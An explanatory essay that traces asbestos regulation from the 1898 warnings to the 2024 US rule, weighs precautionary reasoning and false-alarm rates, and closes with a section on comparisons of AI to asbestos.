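# Asbestos as a "late lesson from early warnings" and the case for regulating AI before harm is proved

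## The asbestos record, from the first warnings to the bans

Asbestos is the trade name for a group of heat-resistant, fibrous minerals that manufacturers can spin, weave or spray. The three main commercial types are chrysotile ("white" asbestos), crocidolite ("blue") and amosite ("brown"). Breathing in the fibres causes three main diseases: asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma. Asbestosis is a scarring of the lungs. Smoking also causes lung cancer, and asbestos and smoking together multiply the risk. Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. It is very rare in people not exposed to asbestos and usually fatal within a year of diagnosis. All three diseases have a long latency, which is the time between first exposure to a hazard and the appearance of harm.

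In 1898 a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1998 the British government decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in general use. *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency (EEA) in 2001, opens with these two dates. The EEA, a European Union body that supplies environmental information to policy-makers, collected fourteen case studies of hazards and examined when the first early warning of each came and what governments then did. An early warning here means a credible report of possible harm made before scientists have established the harm. Asbestos became one of the report's leading examples, and people now compare artificial intelligence to it when arguing over whether to regulate AI before anyone has proved that it does serious damage.

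The EEA's subject was the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection against serious harm. German scientists and officials developed it in the 1970s, when forests were dying and the cause was uncertain. At the 1992 Rio conference, governments adopted a version that covers "serious or irreversible" environmental damage and is limited to "cost-effective measures", so it still requires weighing costs and benefits. Precaution differs from prevention, which is action against a harm whose cause is already established. Action on asbestos would have been precaution at first and prevention once its harm was established.

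In *Asbestos*, the EEA report's chapter on the mineral, Gee and Greenberg focus mainly on Britain. David Gee had visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union health and safety adviser, and Morris Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The EEA told readers that many of the report's authors had this kind of involvement.

### Dust and asbestosis, 1898 to 1931

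Mining of white asbestos began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed over 100 products from it. Lucy Deane, one of the first women factory inspectors in the United Kingdom, listed asbestos work among the four dusty trades that came under observation in 1898. Her evidence was that doctors had attributed cases of lung and bronchial injury to the patients' work, and that the Medical Inspector of Factories had examined the dust under a microscope and seen its "sharp glass-like jagged nature". She said convincing proof would need comparative mortality statistics, which inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to compile even for a single factory. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. The annual reports containing these observations circulated widely among politicians and officials. According to Gee and Greenberg, nobody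 refuted the observations or acted on them.

A year after Deane's report, Dr Montague Murray of Charing Cross Hospital in London saw a 33-year-old man whose lung disease became the first reported case attributed to asbestos dust. The man had spent ten of his fourteen working years in the carding room, which he called the most risky part of the factory. He told Murray that ten people had been working there when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray acknowledged that he had only the patient's word for this. In 1906 he described the case to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases, but added that employers were now said to take considerable trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. The inquiry left asbestos off its list. Gee and Greenberg think Murray's reassurance may have influenced that decision. No one checked the story of the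 nine dead workmates or examined the people still working at the factory.

In the same year a French factory inspector, Auribault, reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and included designs for equipment to capture the dust at its source. The French authorities largely ignored this too. In Britain, experiments with rats in 1911 raised enough suspicion for the Factory Department to press for exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes. The department held two further inquiries, the second in 1917, but found too little evidence to go beyond that.

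Gee and Greenberg write that by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers because of the "assumed injurious conditions" in the industry. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* dates the refusals slightly later, just after the first X-ray descriptions of the disease in 1918, and gives the expected cost of claims as the reason. Whichever date is right, insurers acted on roughly the evidence that British officials had judged insufficient.

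The British evidence against asbestos built up from individual deaths. In 1924 a coroner in Rochdale, home of the Turner Brothers asbestos factory, held the first inquest on an asbestos worker, Nellie Kershaw. Her doctor attributed her death to asbestos poisoning and said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. Medical journals then reported more cases, including four from South Africa, and the government ordered a full inquiry.

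In 1930, E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector who specialised in dust control, published the first health study of asbestos workers. They examined 363 workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis. The share rose with length of service, from zero among those with under four years in the trade to 66% among those with 20 years or more. Such a steep rise is hard to attribute to chance or to some other illness. The true rate was probably higher, since the study included only people still at work and missed those whom the disease had already forced to leave.

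Parliament responded quickly, and in 1931 Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations, along with medical surveillance and compensation for asbestosis. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process. They did not protect insulation workers and others who cut, fitted and stripped the finished material, though their exposure was often worse. Enforcement was slight even inside the factories, where inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

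### The cancers

Doctors in the United States, Germany and Britain began reporting lung cancer in asbestosis patients in the 1930s. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge estimated that about 12% of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer, and produced lung tumours in mice by making them inhale white asbestos. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer a compensable disease when it occurred with any degree of asbestosis.

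Elsewhere the evidence came mostly from autopsies. Sceptics reasonably objected that unusual and complicated cases are more likely to be autopsied, so a high rate of cancer among autopsied cases need not mean a high rate among workers. Answering this objection required researchers to start with a list of workers, follow all of them, and compare the number of deaths with the number that national death rates would predict.

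In 1953 Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to make such a study of the Rochdale workforce. Doll followed 113 men who had worked for 20 or more years in jobs that could expose them to the dust. Thirty-nine had died, against 15.4 expected, and 11 of the deaths were from lung cancer, against 0.8 expected. Gee and Greenberg report this as a tenfold risk. The counts give a ratio of nearly fourteen, but 11 deaths are too few for a precise estimate. The company's directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955.

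In South Africa, C. A. Sleggs, a physician in Kimberley, noticed an unusual number of mesotheliomas, which are rare tumours, among patients from the blue-asbestos district of the northern Cape. Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960), in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, described 33 cases. The patients included housewives, cattle herders, an insurance agent and an accountant, whose occupations did not suggest asbestos exposure, so the researchers traced where each patient had lived as well as worked. Many had grown up beside the mines and played on the waste dumps as children. The accountant had left the district at seven and died of the tumour at 35.

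Two findings strengthened the inference. Pathologists in Johannesburg had examined 10,000 lungs in five years and found no such tumour outside this series. Four of the patients had been exposed to asbestos only in industrial jobs such as lagging boilers and, as far as anyone could find out, had never been in the mining district, which made some other local cause less likely. An addendum brought the total to 47 cases by June 1960, with asbestos exposure in all but two. Wagner and colleagues were more cautious about this figure than most people who have repeated it. They wrote of a "possible association" in the 45 cases and called the pathological evidence "not conclusive", because they had found traces of asbestos disease in the lungs of only eight of the first 33 patients.

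The findings were alarming because some of the exposures had lasted only months and some of the patients had never worked with asbestos. The average latency was about 40 years, compared with 20 to 25 years for lung cancer, so the cases of 1960 reflected conditions around 1920.

Irving Selikoff, a chest physician at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, had asked an asbestos manufacturer for its records and been refused. The insulation workers' union also kept good records, and Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964) used these for *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*. They identified all 632 men on the rolls of two local branches at the end of 1942 and followed them for 20 years. Forty-five died of cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the lung), compared with the 6.6 expected from national rates. Smoking could not explain the gap. The researchers calculated that if every man had smoked a pack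 or more a day, the rate would have been about 3.4 times the national figure, but it was 6.8 times. There were also four mesotheliomas among the 255 deaths, a very high number for so rare a tumour.

The early years of this study also show that a shorter one could easily have been misleading. Between 1943 and 1947, only 28 of the men died, compared with 39.7 expected from national rates, because men fit enough for the trade in 1942 were healthier than average. The excess deaths became clear only in the 1950s.

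In a separate X-ray survey of insulation workers, Selikoff found asbestosis in 339 of the 392 men first exposed at least 20 years earlier. (Gee and Greenberg credit this figure to the 1964 paper, which does not contain it.) These men worked intermittently with materials that often contained only 2% to 20% asbestos. The British rules of 1931 had left out this kind of work.

Newhouse and Thompson reviewed the records of 76 mesothelioma patients at the London Hospital. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of a single asbestos factory. Newhouse and Selikoff both presented their results at a conference in New York in October 1964. By then, Gee and Greenberg write, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. A ban after that point would have been prevention of a known harm rather than precaution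 against an uncertain one.

### From exposure limits to bans

Britain replaced the 1931 rules in 1969 and set a limit for factory air of 2 fibres per millilitre. Officials chose the limit to prevent asbestosis and did not account for cancer, although Doll's paper had appeared fourteen years earlier and Wagner's nine. The limit was too high even to prevent asbestosis. The epidemiologist Julian Peto told a government inquiry in 1978 that one worker in ten would get the disease at that level.

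Public pressure had led to that inquiry. Television programmes in 1971 and 1975 showed conditions at an asbestos plant in Yorkshire, a local member of parliament complained that inspectors were not enforcing the law, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman agreed. In 1979 the inquiry's members recommended a ban on blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn, and a limit of 1 fibre per millilitre for white asbestos. Ministers carried out the recommendations only after a 1982 television programme about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at the same plant for a few months. Doll and others criticised that programme as emotional and unscientific.

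By 1986 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had concluded that all three types of asbestos cause cancer and that no safe level of exposure is known. Sweden banned blue asbestos in 1973 and had a near-total ban by 1986, as *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986* recounts. The Netherlands followed in 1993 and France in 1997. Britain adopted a ban on all forms in 1998 and put it into effect in 1999. The European Union agreed a ban in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to apply it. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* names industry lobbying as a major reason why the Union took so long.

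Canada, a large producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization. A panel ruled for France in 2000, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in early 2001. Canada's main alternative was "controlled use", meaning continued sale with safety rules for those who handle the product. The judges rejected it because nobody had shown that such rules protected building and brake workers well enough. They also held that a government need not quantify a risk before acting against it, and that in setting health policy it need not automatically follow "majority scientific opinion" if qualified and respected scientists hold another view. France hardly needed this last point, since the majority agreed with it by 2001, but the point matters for hazards on which scientists are still divided.

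In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned asbestos in 1989 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on chemicals. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Congress gave the EPA wider powers in 2016, and in March 2024 the agency issued a rule narrower than the 1989 ban. It phases out the remaining uses of white asbestos, including gaskets, brake parts and the diaphragms of chlorine plants. The phase-out periods range from months to years.

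The Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it would reopen the rule, then dropped the plan in July. By June 2026 its lawyers were defending the ban in court (Borst, 2026, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*). The chemical industry argued before the Fifth Circuit that the EPA had gone too far, while a steelworkers' union and a coalition of health groups and firefighters argued that it had not gone far enough. On 19 November 2026 the three judges dismissed all the petitions because no petitioner had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury entitling it to sue (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*).

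So the 2024 rule stands. In *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, a lawyer's commentary, Gelman (2026) calls it the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. But the judges did not decide whether the rule is lawful, and Engelhardt noted that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits. The ban does not cover asbestos already in American buildings.

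### Three delays instead of one

The span from 1898 to 1998 makes a memorable century, but it joins together warnings about different diseases. Deane knew nothing of cancer. An official who took the 1898 report entirely seriously would have ordered ventilation and a survey of workers' health, and would have had no reason to ban the material. Taken disease by disease, the British record looks like this:

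| Disease | First warning | Strong evidence | Main British response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898, Deane | 1930, Merewether and Price | 1931, dust rules for factories, poorly enforced |
| Lung cancer | 1930s, case reports | 1955, Doll | Mid-1980s, compensation, and only alongside asbestosis |
| Mesothelioma | 1960, Wagner and colleagues | 1964, most experts accept the cause | 1999, ban takes effect |

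The delay over dust control lasted 33 years, nearly all of it before strong evidence existed. Rules followed within a year of Merewether and Price's report. The government had failed to look for the evidence sooner, although the methods used in the 1930 survey were already available in 1906. For mesothelioma, most of the delay came after the evidence. Scientists settled the cause in about four years, but the ban took another 35. Lack of proof can explain little of that 35-year delay, so the precautionary principle, a rule for acting under uncertainty, would have been of limited help. Lung cancer falls between these two cases, and the spread of smoking made the effect of asbestos harder to isolate.

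### Deaths and limits since the bans

When the EEA published its report, asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, and the number was still rising. Peto expected about 250,000 mesothelioma cases in western Europe over the following 35 years. A ban cannot quickly reduce these numbers, because the exposures have already happened.

The effects of the ban, and of the decline in asbestos use before it, show in younger generations. *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* reports that mesothelioma killed 184 per million men born in 1940–44 before they turned 50, compared with 35 per million of those born in 1960–64. Over the same span of birth years, counts of blue and brown asbestos fibres in lung tissue fell from about 62 to 11 per milligram, and in men born in the late 1980s the average was 0.5.

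The remaining hazard in Britain comes mostly from old material in buildings, and the dispute is now over how much dust the law should allow when people work on it. The British limit is 0.1 fibres per millilitre, averaged over four hours, a twentieth of the 1969 figure. The European Union cut its own limit from 0.1 to 0.01, averaged over eight hours, from 21 December 2025. That month Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, decided not to follow because it found "no clear evidence" that a lower limit would reduce exposure or improve health (HSE, 2025). British employers must keep exposure as low as is reasonably practicable whatever the limit, and a lower figure would bring most minor jobs under a costly licensing system.

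HSE also declined to apply the European estimates of cancer risk to present-day British workers, because the estimates rest on historical data and assume constant exposure over a working life. Murray made a similar argument in 1906, when he told the inquiry that conditions had improved since his patient fell ill. Evidence about a slow disease always describes past conditions, which invites this argument. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in knowledge the "latency lacuna". HSE's position is stronger than Murray's because HSE does not treat exposures below the limit as safe. But its case depends on employers reducing dust further than the limit requires, and the industry experts it consulted reported gaps in compliance, training and supervision in the riskiest work, the removal of asbestos insulating board.

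## Why waiting for proof failed, and how far the lesson reaches

The Factory Department did not take its 1917 inquiry further because nothing new against asbestos had come to light at home or abroad. The historian Bartrip (1998) quotes this reason in *Too little, too late* and adds that the department never published the results. Officials in this position can say they have found no evidence of harm, but evidence that a substance is safe is harder to get because it requires a study that would probably have detected any harm.

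A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose a dust is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and a study that never produces false positives finds no harm. If the study had a 90% chance of detecting real harm, the probability that the dust is harmful falls from 50% to about 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to about 47%, so the study provides almost no evidence that the dust is safe.

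Most early research on asbestos was weak. Merewether and Price were the first in Britain to survey the health of asbestos workers. Later, three in-house investigations at Rochdale found no sign of lung cancer, but the company doctor, Knox, admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". Doll then found a large excess of lung cancer in the same workforce.

Gee and Greenberg trace the confusion to Murray's 1906 evidence. This is a little unfair to Murray, who had reported a case of harm. The inquiry's members made the worse mistake by not following up the case.

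A related error is the "healthy survivors fallacy". Deane wrote in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, but that they are "the survivors of their mates". When Knox visited the Canadian mines in 1952, he reported being assured that many vigorous men over 70 still worked there. Gee met the same argument at British plants in the 1980s, where workers pointed to the retired men who came to the annual pensioners' party. Those men showed only that some workers survive, which is why Doll and Selikoff also counted the workers who had died.

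### The latency lacuna

Even a researcher who avoids both errors may have to wait decades for an answer. Suppose someone had asked in 1955 whether the dust rules of 1931 had removed the danger of cancer. Nobody hired under those rules had been exposed for more than 24 years, and lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to appear. Mesothelioma takes about 40 years on average, so even among the first recruits the typical case would not appear until about 1971. Doll's study could not settle the question, because a man with 20 years' service in 1953 had started by 1933, and most of Doll's subjects had probably begun in the older, dustier conditions.

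This is the latency lacuna, and it reopened each time the government changed the rules. Greenberg (2004), in *The British approach to asbestos standard setting*, describes a hundred years of successively lower standards, which at first purported to prevent asbestosis and later to keep asbestosis and cancer at acceptable levels. Adding the usual latencies to three of these standards gives the following dates for the first workers hired under each:

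| British standard | Lung cancer | Typical mesothelioma | Next change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931, dust control in factories | 1951–56 | about 1971 | 1969 |
| 1969, 2 fibres per millilitre | 1989–94 | about 2009 | early 1980s |
| 1984, 0.5 fibres per millilitre for white asbestos | 2004–09 | about 2024 | 1987 |

In each case the rules changed before a typical mesothelioma could appear. Some mesotheliomas take much longer than average to develop. In the Court of Appeal's *White Ors v SSHSC and Cuthbert v Taylor Woodrow* (2024), the claim was that Derek Cuthbert had breathed asbestos dust while working on a school building between about 1956 and 1959. He learned that he had mesothelioma in March 2021.

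People who overlook the delay between asbestos exposure and disease tend to announce success too early. At the New York conference of 1964, researchers presented a study of the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory as support for the view that its special hazards to life may have disappeared. The rules were then 33 years old, and the study left out people who cut and fitted asbestos products elsewhere. Selikoff and the Factory Department included those workers, and neither saw disease rates falling.

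But scientists can partly fill the lacuna, a gap in direct observation, by estimating the effect of a new, lower dose from what happened at older, higher ones. This is how Peto could criticise the 1969 limit in 1978, before the workers hired under it had grown old. Such estimates depend on an assumption about how risk falls with dose, which opponents can dispute. Gee and Greenberg's answer is to settle the burden of proof in advance. They would have regulators assume that present exposure to a carcinogen is unsafe unless good evidence shows otherwise, especially where nobody has found a threshold below which it does no harm.

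### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In its 2001 conclusions, the European Environment Agency (EEA) used asbestos to distinguish three states of knowledge. Under risk, people know both the kind of harm and its probability. The EEA puts asbestos in this state from 1965 and calls the matching response "prevention". Under uncertainty, people know the kind of harm but not its probability, and the response is "precautionary prevention". Under ignorance, nobody has thought of the harm, as with mesothelioma before 1959. The EEA reserves "precaution" for this last state, which is narrower than the usual meaning because that also covers action under uncertainty.

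The EEA's table lists no asbestos example under "uncertainty", but the dates suggest two: the dust disease from 1898 to 1930, and lung cancer from the 1930s until 1955. A precautionary principle could have made the most difference in these periods.

Ignorance is harder to act on, since no official can regulate a danger nobody has imagined. The EEA recommends general measures: long-term monitoring, caution about substances that persist in the environment or the body, and less reliance on a single material. The asbestos record offers some support for this. Gee and Greenberg point out that stricter dust control against asbestosis would also have prevented some of the later cancers. The substitutes for asbestos are a better example. In 1979 the Health and Safety Executive predicted that other long, thin, durable fibres would probably cause cancer too, and the International Agency for Research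 on Cancer later confirmed this for some synthetic fibres.

More knowledge would not always have led to action. *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, quotes the preface to the agency's first volume, which called a lack of political will "an even more important factor" in these histories than a lack of trusted information. The long delay over mesothelioma fits this view.

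### Weighing the two kinds of error

A regulator can err by treating something harmful as safe (a false negative) or something safe as harmful (a false positive). Scientists conventionally guard against false positives. They usually accept an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time, and small studies held to this standard miss many real effects. This is sensible for building reliable knowledge, but it doesn't account for the consequences of either error.

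A simple rule does take account of it. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *L* the loss that action would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing by *L* shows that action is justified when the probability exceeds *C*/*L*. If a measure costs a tenth of the loss it would avoid, a probability just over 10% is enough. The EEA gives no formula but reasons similarly. It says the proof required should depend on the size of the potential harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. It describes a range of standards from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt", and calls the choice between them a political decision.

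The threshold of evidence also depends on the measure. In 1906 a health survey of one factory would have cost little, so Murray's unconfirmed story about nine dead workmates was enough to justify one. A ban would have cost far more, so it would have needed much stronger evidence.

Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate of *L* for the Netherlands. In a 1999 study, Heerings calculated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders in costs between 1969 and 2030, so the earlier ban would have avoided nearly two-thirds of the total. Heerings did the study for Greenpeace Netherlands, a campaigning organisation, so the figures should carry less weight than an independent estimate would.

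By 1965 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, so the probability of harm, *p*, was close to 1. On Heerings's figures, a ban costing up to about 41 billion guilders would then have been worthwhile, even with no value placed on the lives saved. If the probability had been only 10% and the potential loss the same, a ban costing up to 4.1 billion guilders would still have paid for itself, and would have spared 3,400 victims on average.

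This calculation has two problems. First, Gee and Greenberg give no figure for *C*, the cost to the Dutch economy of doing without asbestos from 1965. Second, most of the harm lay decades ahead, and an economist who discounts future losses at 4% a year counts a loss 40 years away at about a fifth of its size. A long latency therefore makes early action look less worthwhile.

The rule is limited because nobody can supply a value for *p* under ignorance. It also treats a substance as either harmful or harmless, and the US National Academies noted of a similar analysis that actual problems are generally less black and white.

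Gee and Greenberg qualify their advice with a proportionality condition, which requires a measure's expected benefits, including secondary ones, to be "significant in relation to the costs". This is looser than the rule above, since a benefit can be significant without exceeding the cost. They accept that more precaution would sometimes mean restricting things that later prove safe, but believe the asbestos case "strongly suggests" that society would still gain overall. A single case, even one this harmful, is weak evidence for a claim about regulation in general.

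### Why market prices left out the damage

Manufacturers had little reason to make this calculation, because other people bore most of the loss. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965, while the cost of the illness fell on workers, their families, the health service, insurers and the owners of contaminated buildings. The company paid widows of men with asbestosis £1 a week, a sum largely unchanged since the 1930s. The price of asbestos left out the costs that fell on others, which economists call external costs, so it was well below the full cost to society. This encouraged people to use more asbestos and gave inventors less reason to develop alternatives.

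Compensation claims eventually made the companies bear some of the cost. In 1994 Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion. But a liability that arrives 30 or 40 years later has little influence on the managers who make the original decision, and in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution* (2013) Gee notes that insurers may cover much of it. The delay also hurt some companies. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos firm, was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it. A former director later argued that medical research, insistent warnings and strict dust control would have saved lives and probably the industry.

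### Lives saved from fire

Asbestos also prevented deaths, and a fair calculation has to count them. In 1967 the *Lancet*, a British medical journal, called banning asbestos in all circumstances "ludicrous", saying that it was often irreplaceable and could "save more lives than it can possibly endanger". A writer in 1919 estimated that theatre fires worldwide had killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and claimed that asbestos insulation could have prevented 95% of those deaths. Asbestos brake linings saved lives on the roads, and asbestos boiler insulation saved fuel.

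The death counts do not support the *Lancet*'s argument. Even if the 1919 claim was right, asbestos would have saved about 2,100 people over two decades, fewer than its cancers were killing each year in the United Kingdom alone by the 1990s. The 2,100 covers only theatre fires, which are part of the benefit, but the argument's larger weakness is the claim that asbestos was "irreplaceable". A ban deprives people only of the advantages asbestos has over the next best material. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg attribute the substitutes' slow spread partly to the low price of asbestos and partly to industry cartels that tried to hold them back.

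The objection is stronger for earlier decades, when some uses may have had no good substitute. For that period, it is a reason to control dust rather than ban asbestos, and the first warnings called for dust control.

### Hindsight

Bartrip argues that historians have read the early warnings with too much hindsight. The Chief Inspector's annual report for 1899 ran to 536 pages and gave asbestos fewer than six lines. Thomas Oliver's *Dangerous Trades* (1902), a standard work of 891 pages, mentioned it once. The industry was small, with 3,762 employees at the 1921 census. Doctors easily mistook asbestosis for tuberculosis, and sick workers left the factories, so inspectors no longer saw them. In Bartrip's view, there was no compelling evidence or sustained call for regulation until the late 1920s, and officials then moved quickly.

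Greenberg, one of the historians Bartrip had attacked, replied with the legal scholar Nick Wikeley in *Too little, too late* (Greenberg and Wikeley, 1999), which reused Bartrip's own title. Bartrip's answer lists their main charges: a substantial body of work had pointed to the danger before 1928, manufacturers had tried to limit the rules, and Bartrip had ignored latency and relied on death statistics that missed many cases. The historian Geoffrey Tweedale, whose work Bartrip also counted as part of the consensus, found that at least 12 workers from two Turner Brothers factories had died by 1930 with asbestosis given as a full or partial cause.

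In *Rejoinder*, Bartrip concedes that the 1931 rules did not go far enough but maintains that this became apparent only in the 1960s. On latency, he cites 27 years of official figures showing a falling death rate in the factories. That period is long enough to provide some evidence about asbestosis but too short for mesothelioma. Bartrip also discloses that Turner & Newall, the parent company of Turner Brothers, gave him support and unrestricted access to its archive. Greenberg also had a connection, as a former Medical Inspector of Factories.

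Bartrip argues persuasively that the warnings were faint at the time, and anyone who dates a century of wilful neglect from 1898 has to answer him. But his explanation of why the evidence was thin supports his opponents. If sick workers leave and doctors mistake their disease for another, a short official inquiry will find little, which is a reason to commission a proper survey. His objection also does not apply to the delay after 1964, when the evidence was strong by the standards of the day.

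Other institutions have tried to judge the past by what people knew then. In a claim over asbestos at a power station, the UK Supreme Court recorded the trial judge's finding that the worker's exposure had not exceeded levels thought in the 1950s and 1960s to be unlikely to pose any real risk. The EEA asked the 2001 volume's authors to judge decisions in the "spirit of the times", according to edie's news article *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. This instruction may make authors fairer to past officials, but it cannot correct for how the cases were chosen.

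### Selection and false alarms

All fourteen cases in the EEA's 2001 collection were hazards that had proved real or that its contributors believed to be real. Such a collection can show how governments mishandle true warnings, but not what share of warnings are true, which is the starting value for *p* in the rule above.

The European Environment Agency had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution and found none suitable. In 2013 it called this an "acknowledged gap" and devoted a chapter of the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* to filling it.

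For that chapter, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books critical of regulation or of health scares. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. An authority had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", defined as at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four cases passed. The chapter's full list divides as follows:

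| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Alarm, but no regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Action against one risk created another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

Asbestos is on the list twice, in schools as a real risk and in hair dryers as an alarm that led to no regulation.

The four false positives were a 1977 cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, extra maize planting in 1971 to guard against a crop disease, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. After a virus resembling that of 1918 killed one soldier and made several others ill, President Ford ordered swine flu vaccines for the whole country. About 40 million people received one, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome,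 a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated, and six of the patients had died. False positives can therefore kill people as well as waste money, though Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent justified precaution. Critics dispute how the cases were classified. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier version of the review classed some risks as real merely because nobody had found a safe threshold, or because regulators had assumed that children were exposed to contaminated soil. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real. The Scientific Alliance, in a critique published by Cambridge Network, complained that the definition of a false positive excludes scares that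 never led to regulation. The clearest example is the false link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine although no government restricted it. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

The 32 undecided cases alone could raise the number of false positives from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list, if all of them turned out to be regulated and harmless.

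Even sorting the 88 cases perfectly would not give a base rate, meaning the share of all warnings that prove false, because critics had already picked out these cases as mistaken. The list omits hazards so well established that nobody calls them false alarms, as well as alarms that people quickly forgot. To find the base rate, a researcher would have to collect warnings without regard to how they turned out and follow them all, much as Selikoff followed every man on the union's rolls.

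Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to this. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book of the same name, he took 31 public controversies over health hazards from 1948 to 1971, catalogued by an earlier researcher, and judged a generation later whether the warnings were valid. Eighteen were valid and 13 (about 42%) were false. Warnings that never became controversies are missing here too, so the figure is only a rough guide. If a warning starts with a 58% chance of being valid, acting on it would be worthwhile whenever the loss avoided was at least 1.7 times the cost of acting.

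Mazur also looked for signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones, and found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from government agents or citizens' groups. This finding fits poorly with one of Gee and Greenberg's lessons, that authorities should take seriously the observations of lay people, family doctors and factory inspectors. Deane was a government inspector with no study to support her, so by Mazur's test her warning would initially have been less likely to be true than one from a hospital or university, but still likely enough to justify a survey.

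## In what respects AI resembles asbestos

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, compared AI to asbestos at a medical conference in 2019. "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos," he said, according to HealthExec's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare*. In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* quotes Zittrain's reasons: machine learning is everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it, it may have "latent bad effects", and people may regret these only when it is "too hard to get it all out".

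In 2020 Zittrain made a narrower claim, that AI in health care could resemble asbestos if people did it wrong. The Harvard Gazette's *AI revolution in medicine* gives two examples. After students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, Google's software identified it as guacamole with complete certainty. Other researchers found gender and skin-type biases in three commercial face-recognition programs. Researchers found these hidden faults by testing and did not have to wait decades for people to fall ill.

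In *Machine learning's crumbling foundations* (2021), a post on his blog Pluralistic, the novelist and technology journalist Cory Doctorow compared insecure computer code to asbestos. *AI can't do your job* (March 2025) made the same comparison with chatbots replacing American federal workers. That September he extended it to AI in general, writing that "AI is the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society" (Pluralistic, 2025). Doctorow argues that salesmen persuade employers to replace workers with AI that cannot do the work. He expects companies to shut the models off when the investment bubble bursts, and by then the workers will have retrained, retired or given up. *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage* repeats the comparison and predicts that removing the asbestos will take "a generation or more".

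Doctorow wants to puncture the AI bubble as soon as possible, which is a different aim from regulating dangerous AI before anyone proves harm. Wilkins, in *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*, quotes Doctorow's view that AI will not become superintelligent. The comparison with asbestos is also loose in one respect, because people kept asbestos for its very good fire resistance, whereas Doctorow complains that AI fails at its job.

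That premise is too sweeping. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Doctorow relies on an MIT study in which 95% of commercial AI deployments had no measurable effect on profits. But profits from AI can lag well behind its capabilities. The Harvard Gazette describes a 2019 system that detected lung cancer with 94% accuracy and beat six radiologists. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so an employer who replaces a radiologist with such a system may still leave much of the job undone. As these systems improve, though, poor work becomes less of a risk than people forgetting how to do the work themselves.

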